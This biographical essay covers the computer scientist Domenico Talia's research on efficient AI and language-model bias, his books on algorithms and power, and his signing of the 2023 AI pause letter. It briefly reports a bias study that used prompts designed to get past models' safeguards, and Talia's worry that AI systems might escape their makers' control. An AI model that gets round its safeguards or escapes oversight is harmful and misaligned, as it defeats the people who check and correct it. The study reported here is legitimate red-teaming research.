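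How much this matters for AI as a whole depends on how often people use the models. Morabito notes that a single answer takes very little energy compared with training, but that models produce a great many answers. Cantini and colleagues cite an estimate that answering accounts for 80–90% of AI's computing power. If that estimate is right, it makes sense to focus on reducing the computing power each answer needs, but a small student model can replace a large one only on narrow tasks.

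Talia also co-wrote TinyTTA (2024) with a group at Cambridge. It lets a model on a small device adapt to changing conditions, such as a sensor becoming noisy, by updating only small parts of the network. Belcastro and colleagues report that it was the only such system able to run on a microcontroller with 512 KB of memory. A 2025 paper by Cantini, M. Capalbo and Talia presents a way to estimate the emissions of candidate networks at the design stage, using little computation.

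### Social bias in language models

Belcastro and colleagues stretch the word "sustainability" to include fairness, and the group's studies of bias have little to do with energy. The one practical connection is a warning by Cantini, Orsino and Talia that a student model might also copy biases in its teacher model's reasons.

In the first study, Cantini, Cosenza, Orsino and Talia (2024) asked language models to complete sentences about people by choosing between a stereotype and its opposite. The sentences covered age, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. They counted how often each model chose the stereotype, chose the opposite, refused, or softened the statement, and combined the counts into a safety score for each category. Where a model scored well, they tested it again with prompts designed to get around its safeguards and measured how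 far the score fell.

No model withstood every kind of pressure. The models were especially weak on gender and age, and some small models did better than larger ones on certain kinds of bias. So a good score on ordinary questions doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, because its safeguards may only be hiding the bias.

In 2025 the group released CLEAR-Bias, a public collection of 4,400 prompts, for a larger test. It adds three categories for overlapping identities, such as gender together with ethnicity, and covers 37 social groups. But 4,200 of the prompts are altered versions of 200 originals, only about five per group, so results for a whole category are more reliable than results for one group within it. A language model does the scoring, so its biases could affect the results. SCALab also lists a later workshop paper on bias in reasoning models, which work through a problem before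 they answer, and a forthcoming chapter on bias in health-care AI.

### Current posts

Talia is still professor of computer engineering at DIMES, the University of Calabria's department of computer engineering, modelling, electronics and systems, and leads SCALab. Talia's undated DIMES page also lists the honorary professorship at Amity University, the adjunct professorship at Fuzhou University and a partnership in DtoK Lab. In 2025 Euro-Par listed Talia as a member of several journals' editorial boards, including those of *IEEE Computer*, *ACM Computing Surveys* and *Future Generation Computer Systems*. Talia continued to publish papers in 2026, including a survey of systems that divide work between small devices and the cloud.

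## Books and public appeals on algorithms and AI, 2018 to 2026

Talia was writing for people outside computing before publishing a first book on algorithms. In *Le ombre di Talia e le memorie dell'infanzia*, Veltri (2023) mentions Talia's story collections, a travel book and contributions to newspapers and magazines, in addition to the scientific work. The earliest title Veltri lists from Rubbettino, a Calabrian publisher, is *Il colore del cielo e altre ipotesi* (The Colour of the Sky and Other Hypotheses), from 2017. A book on big data followed in 2018.

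Talia's books on algorithms are clearly meant to help readers understand the digital systems around them, but it isn't clear why he began writing them. In 2023 he told newspapers that he wrote his new childhood memoir to give a voice to people who had lived in the far south of Italy. He gave no such reason for the books on computing.

### The computable society

*La società calcolabile e i big data* (Talia, 2018) came out in English as *Big Data and the Computable Society* (Talia, 2019). The title refers to a society in which algorithms can trace and calculate how people and organisations behave. The English edition has 29 short chapters in 184 pages, on subjects ranging from data brokers and opinion polls to a wristband, patented by Amazon, that would track warehouse workers' hands and vibrate to direct them.

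Talia's central argument is that whoever controls data and algorithms gains power over other people. He starts with how companies get the data. A supermarket loyalty card records what each customer bought, when and at what price, so the supermarket can match vouchers to that customer's habits. Web companies provide free search, email and maps and collect data in return. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, hold files on people who have never heard of them. One of them, Acxiom, claimed to have about 1,500 items on each of nearly 800 million people, or some 1.2 trillion in all. Nobody could read that much, so the owners need data mining software, which Talia had been developing for about two decades.

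Talia next argued that algorithms can find out things about people that other people can't. His example was an experiment at Northwestern University in the United States, where researchers recorded the brain signals of 28 volunteers as they read words one at a time. Some of the word sequences came from the opening chapter of Émile Zola's novel *Doctor Pascal*, and others were the same words in random order. An algorithm could tell from the signals, with 90% accuracy, whether the reader had understood the text. Talia concluded that, at least for this task, the system had become more intelligent than the people who wrote it.

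That seems too strong. Telling a novel from scrambled words is much easier than telling whether someone has understood a difficult paragraph, and guessing between two equally common cases would be right half the time. A thermometer also detects things that people can't, and nobody calls it intelligent. But the argument about power depends only on algorithms detecting useful facts about a great many people, not on machines being intelligent.

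It also requires that the owners can change what people do, and knowing someone's habits doesn't guarantee that. Still, a small influence on each person can be worth a lot to a company. Suppose better targeting raises the share of people who buy a product from 2.0% to 2.2%. Hardly anyone has changed their behaviour, but among 100 million people the company makes 200,000 extra sales. A shift that size could also decide a close election if political messages worked equally well, but that is much less certain.

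### Why online protest does not restore the balance

In his opening chapter, Talia argues that the internet does not give the public power in return, even though anyone can now publish. He draws on Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born German philosopher who calls people online a "digital swarm", isolated individuals who get angry together but never form a lasting group.

Talia mostly agrees with Han. Online communication could in principle run equally in both directions, but those who already hold power use it skilfully to spread their own message. Talia compares a wave of angry posts to a placebo because it makes people feel that they have acted. The anger spreads faster than a traditional protest and fades just as fast, before anyone has built an organisation that could negotiate or keep up the pressure. He disagrees with Han that people online are isolated, and thinks they are weakly connected.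 He also sees hope in a small minority who produce their own information and analysis instead of passing on other people's.

This is a philosophical argument, and the chapter has no data on how often online campaigns succeed. The #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment, which spread online in October 2017 and led to many powerful men losing their jobs, fits Talia's view better than it first appears to. Newspaper investigations had started it, lawyers and existing organisations helped to carry it on, and Talia allows that more continuous online activity sometimes has lasting effects.

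### What Talia proposes

The most concrete remedy in *Big Data and the Computable Society* is law. Talia quotes the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who warned of a "dictatorship of the algorithm". Rodotà pointed to European and national rules that let people know the logic of automated processing and forbid decisions based only on an automated evaluation of someone's personality. Talia adds that nobody should be able to excuse a harmful result by blaming the algorithm.

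These rules already existed when Talia wrote, and the European Union's new data protection regulation carried over similar ones in May 2018. Part of the difficulty is applying them. If a bank's computer recommends rejecting a loan and an employee approves every recommendation within seconds, the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The rules also protect individuals one at a time, so they do little about the 200,000 extra sales in the example above, where no single customer has suffered a decision worth contesting.

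Talia's other proposals are more general. He wants people to organise more steadily, and the book has chapters on open data and the role of governments in innovation. He later emphasised public understanding and ethics in software more.

### *L'impero dell'algoritmo* and its reviewers

Talia's second book on the subject, *L'impero dell'algoritmo* (The Empire of the Algorithm), came out in 2021. It begins with prehistoric people, who had to carry out certain actions in a certain order to light a fire, feed it and keep it going. That sequence was already an algorithm, although nobody wrote it down. The decisive change came in the mid-20th century, when programmers began to give such sequences of instructions to electronic computers.

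The political argument is sharper than in the first book. Mazzotti (2023), in *Il futuro, l'intelligenza delle macchine e l'Impero degli Algoritmi*, quotes a passage in which Talia describes a growing market in data about every part of life, where only a few giant companies know what is for sale and what it is worth. Talia calls the new technological elite the "razza padrona" (roughly "ruling caste") of billions of lives. Italians know the phrase as the title of a 1974 book about the managers of state industry.

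Buyers and sellers in an ordinary market can compare prices, but someone who trades personal data for free email can't tell whether the exchange is fair, because only the company knows what the data earns. The user can't bargain and may not realise that a sale has taken place.

*L'impero dell'algoritmo* also includes a remark by the researcher Kevin Slavin that people are now writing algorithms they cannot read. Talia raised a similar worry in 2023. He thinks that society is moving towards total automation and that calculation is prevailing over emotion and conscience.

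Both reviewers liked the book, but neither tested its argument. *L'impero dell'algoritmo* (2021), in the Italian daily La Ragione, praised Talia for explaining the subject without requiring readers to be mathematicians, and concluded that people should understand algorithms so that they can use them without being used by them. Mazzotti called the book excellent and easy to read despite its demanding subjects. He also mixed in his own opinions, for example on American control of the digital world, so his review is a better guide to the book where it quotes Talia directly.

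### Forgetting, and a third book

At the launch of the memoir in June 2023, Talia connected human memory with AI. *Così narro vite minute di gente comune* (Riera, 2023) quotes him on research that tries to make machines forget the data they started from. He said machines tend to keep everything, including information that could be disastrous once the world has changed.

It is hard to make such systems forget what they have learned. An engineer can quickly delete a customer's record from a database, but once a model has learned from that record, the record's influence is spread over many of the model's internal numbers and mixed with the influence of all the other records. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the record. For a large model this takes a great deal of computation, so researchers are looking for methods that need less. Talia had already written in the 2019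 book about how difficult it is to forget, both for people and on the internet.

The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society of computer scientists, published the third book, *From Algorithms to Thinking Machines* (Talia, 2023), in English on 25 September 2023. At 308 pages, it is the longest of the three. It explains computing, data and machine learning, then discusses their effects on work and politics.

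Here Talia extends the argument about power from companies to governments. The book deals at length with how corporations, governments and autocratic regimes use algorithms to influence people, laws and markets. It also discusses ethical principles for programmers and value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people actually want. These differ from Rodotà's remedy because they concern how developers build a system rather than what the law lets its owner do with it. They can't replace the law, because a system that does exactly what its owner wants doesn't protect voters from an owner who wants to manipulate them.

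### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, issued an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Supporters wanted AI companies to use the pause to develop safety protocols. They also wanted new regulators and ways to tell real material from artificial.

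Talia was one of the Italian signatories, and Rociola, in *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti* (2023), reported his reasons in the newspaper la Repubblica on 29 March. Talia accepted that nobody can stop innovation but called this an exceptional case. He gave five main reasons:

- Everything was happening too fast, and GPT-5 might be ready in a few months.
- Even the people who made these systems didn't know what they could do, or why they did certain things, so they might get out of control.
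- Nobody could prevent chatbots from spreading disinformation, perhaps in especially vulnerable communities.
- The technology would change the work of hundreds of millions of people, above all in intellectual jobs.
- The big private companies cared only about Wall Street.

The second reason is closest to Talia's own field. Developers train a chatbot by adjusting billions of numbers and then test what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Skillicorn and Talia's 1998 warning about the limits of testing also applies, because a chatbot has to respond to almost anything a user might type, and nobody had a method for building one that was sure to behave correctly.

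A six-month pause would have best addressed the first two reasons, by giving researchers more time to study the existing systems. It would have done little about disinformation or jobs in the short run, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed available. If the fifth reason is right, the companies were unlikely to agree, because any company that stopped would have given its rivals a six-month advantage. Talia replied, in effect, that the appeal came from entrepreneurs as well as academics, so the companies would hear it from people like themselves.

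### Objections from researchers the letter cited

The letter cited 12 pieces of research, and some of the researchers objected. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen AI ethics research at Google, told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful" than GPT-4 meant. A pause can't be enforced unless that limit is defined. One possible measure is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which would take an exascale computer about 116 days. Computation is only a rough measure, because better methods can produce a stronger model with less of it.

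Mitchell also thought the letter drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing. She and three co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, accused its writers of "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that accountability lies "not with the artefacts but with their builders". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, agreed with parts of the letter but disliked how it used her work. She had argued that existing AI could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence.

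Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a researcher for one sentence didn't mean the researcher supported the letter. Some critics suspected Elon Musk, a prominent signatory, of trying to slow down competitors. Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter, although the Musk Foundation was the institute's main funder.

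Talia's position was closer to the critics' than his signature on the letter suggests. His concerns about disinformation, jobs and corporate power were about present-day problems, and the warning in his 2019 book against blaming the algorithm is almost the same point that Mitchell and her co-authors made about builders. They disagreed mainly about loss of control, which Talia feared and the critics regarded largely as a distraction. The critics also objected to how the letter framed the problem, and by signing it Talia supported that framing as well as the pause.

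### GPT-5 and the pause that did not happen

Talia's suggestion that GPT-5 might be only months away was wrong. OpenAI released it in August 2025, more than 28 months after the interview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The broader worry about speed was better founded, since models stronger than GPT-4 came out well before GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was arguably the first.

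No general pause followed the letter. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini model, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI delayed starting on GPT-5, but it kept improving GPT-4 and made no agreement with its competitors, so this wasn't the kind of pause the signatories wanted.

Two days after Talia's interview appeared, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT until late April. The dispute was about privacy and didn't stop anyone from training a model, but it showed that a regulator with a specific legal rule could make an AI company act within days, which the letter had not done despite its 1,800 signatures.

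### The extinction statement

Talia apparently signed a second appeal soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories call for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid lists Talia among 350 experts and managers who signed a warning about AI, and quotes an interview with the news service TGCOM24 in which Talia explains the decision. Early press reports on the extinction statement gave the same number. Talia isn't among the prominent signatories that the Center for AI Safety displays, so the claim rests on TecnoAndroid's account.

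In the interview, Talia said that AI could harm "part of" humanity if people used it to manipulate information worldwide, make unchecked decisions with social consequences, build or direct robot soldiers and military infrastructure, or replace human workers on a large scale. He considered these possibilities real enough to justify warning the public by signing.

None of this amounts to extinction. Military use comes closest, if it includes control of nuclear weapons, but Talia didn't say that in the interview. The signature is therefore weak evidence that Talia thinks AI might kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety presents the statement as a way to open discussion, and Talia seems to have treated it similarly, as a general warning.

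Talia's emphasis had also changed since March, when he worried that the systems might escape their makers' control. All four of the later examples depend on what people choose to do with the systems. This is closer to the argument of his books, in which the danger comes from whoever owns the algorithm.

The second appeal fits awkwardly with that argument because its other signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the kind of company that Talia had accused of caring only about Wall Street. The Italian news site L'Indipendente called the executives' warning hypocritical in the title of its article *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023), and noted that Altman and several colleagues wanted oversight at the level of the United Nations, on the model of the International Atomic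 Energy Agency. An executive can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit the company. The statement does not specify who would write those rules, which a reader of Talia's books would want to know.

### After 2023

Talia later contributed to *Il fuoco di Prometeo* (Benanti, Caligiuri and colleagues), a collection on intelligence services and AI. The publisher stresses in its description that nobody knows where the world is going in such a hurry. Talia made a similar complaint in March 2023, but the description covers the whole volume, not his contribution.

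In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched an appeal to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Italy, L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025) repeats the objection that the 2023 pause letter had moved attention from concrete problems to remote ones, and warns that the new appeal could do the same. It is unclear whether Talia supported the new appeal.

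Talia doesn't seem to have publicly renewed or withdrawn the call for a pause between 2024 and 2026, so there is no good reason to say his position has changed. The research on bias and energy use in those years deals with problems of existing AI, which both supporters and opponents of a pause consider worth solving.
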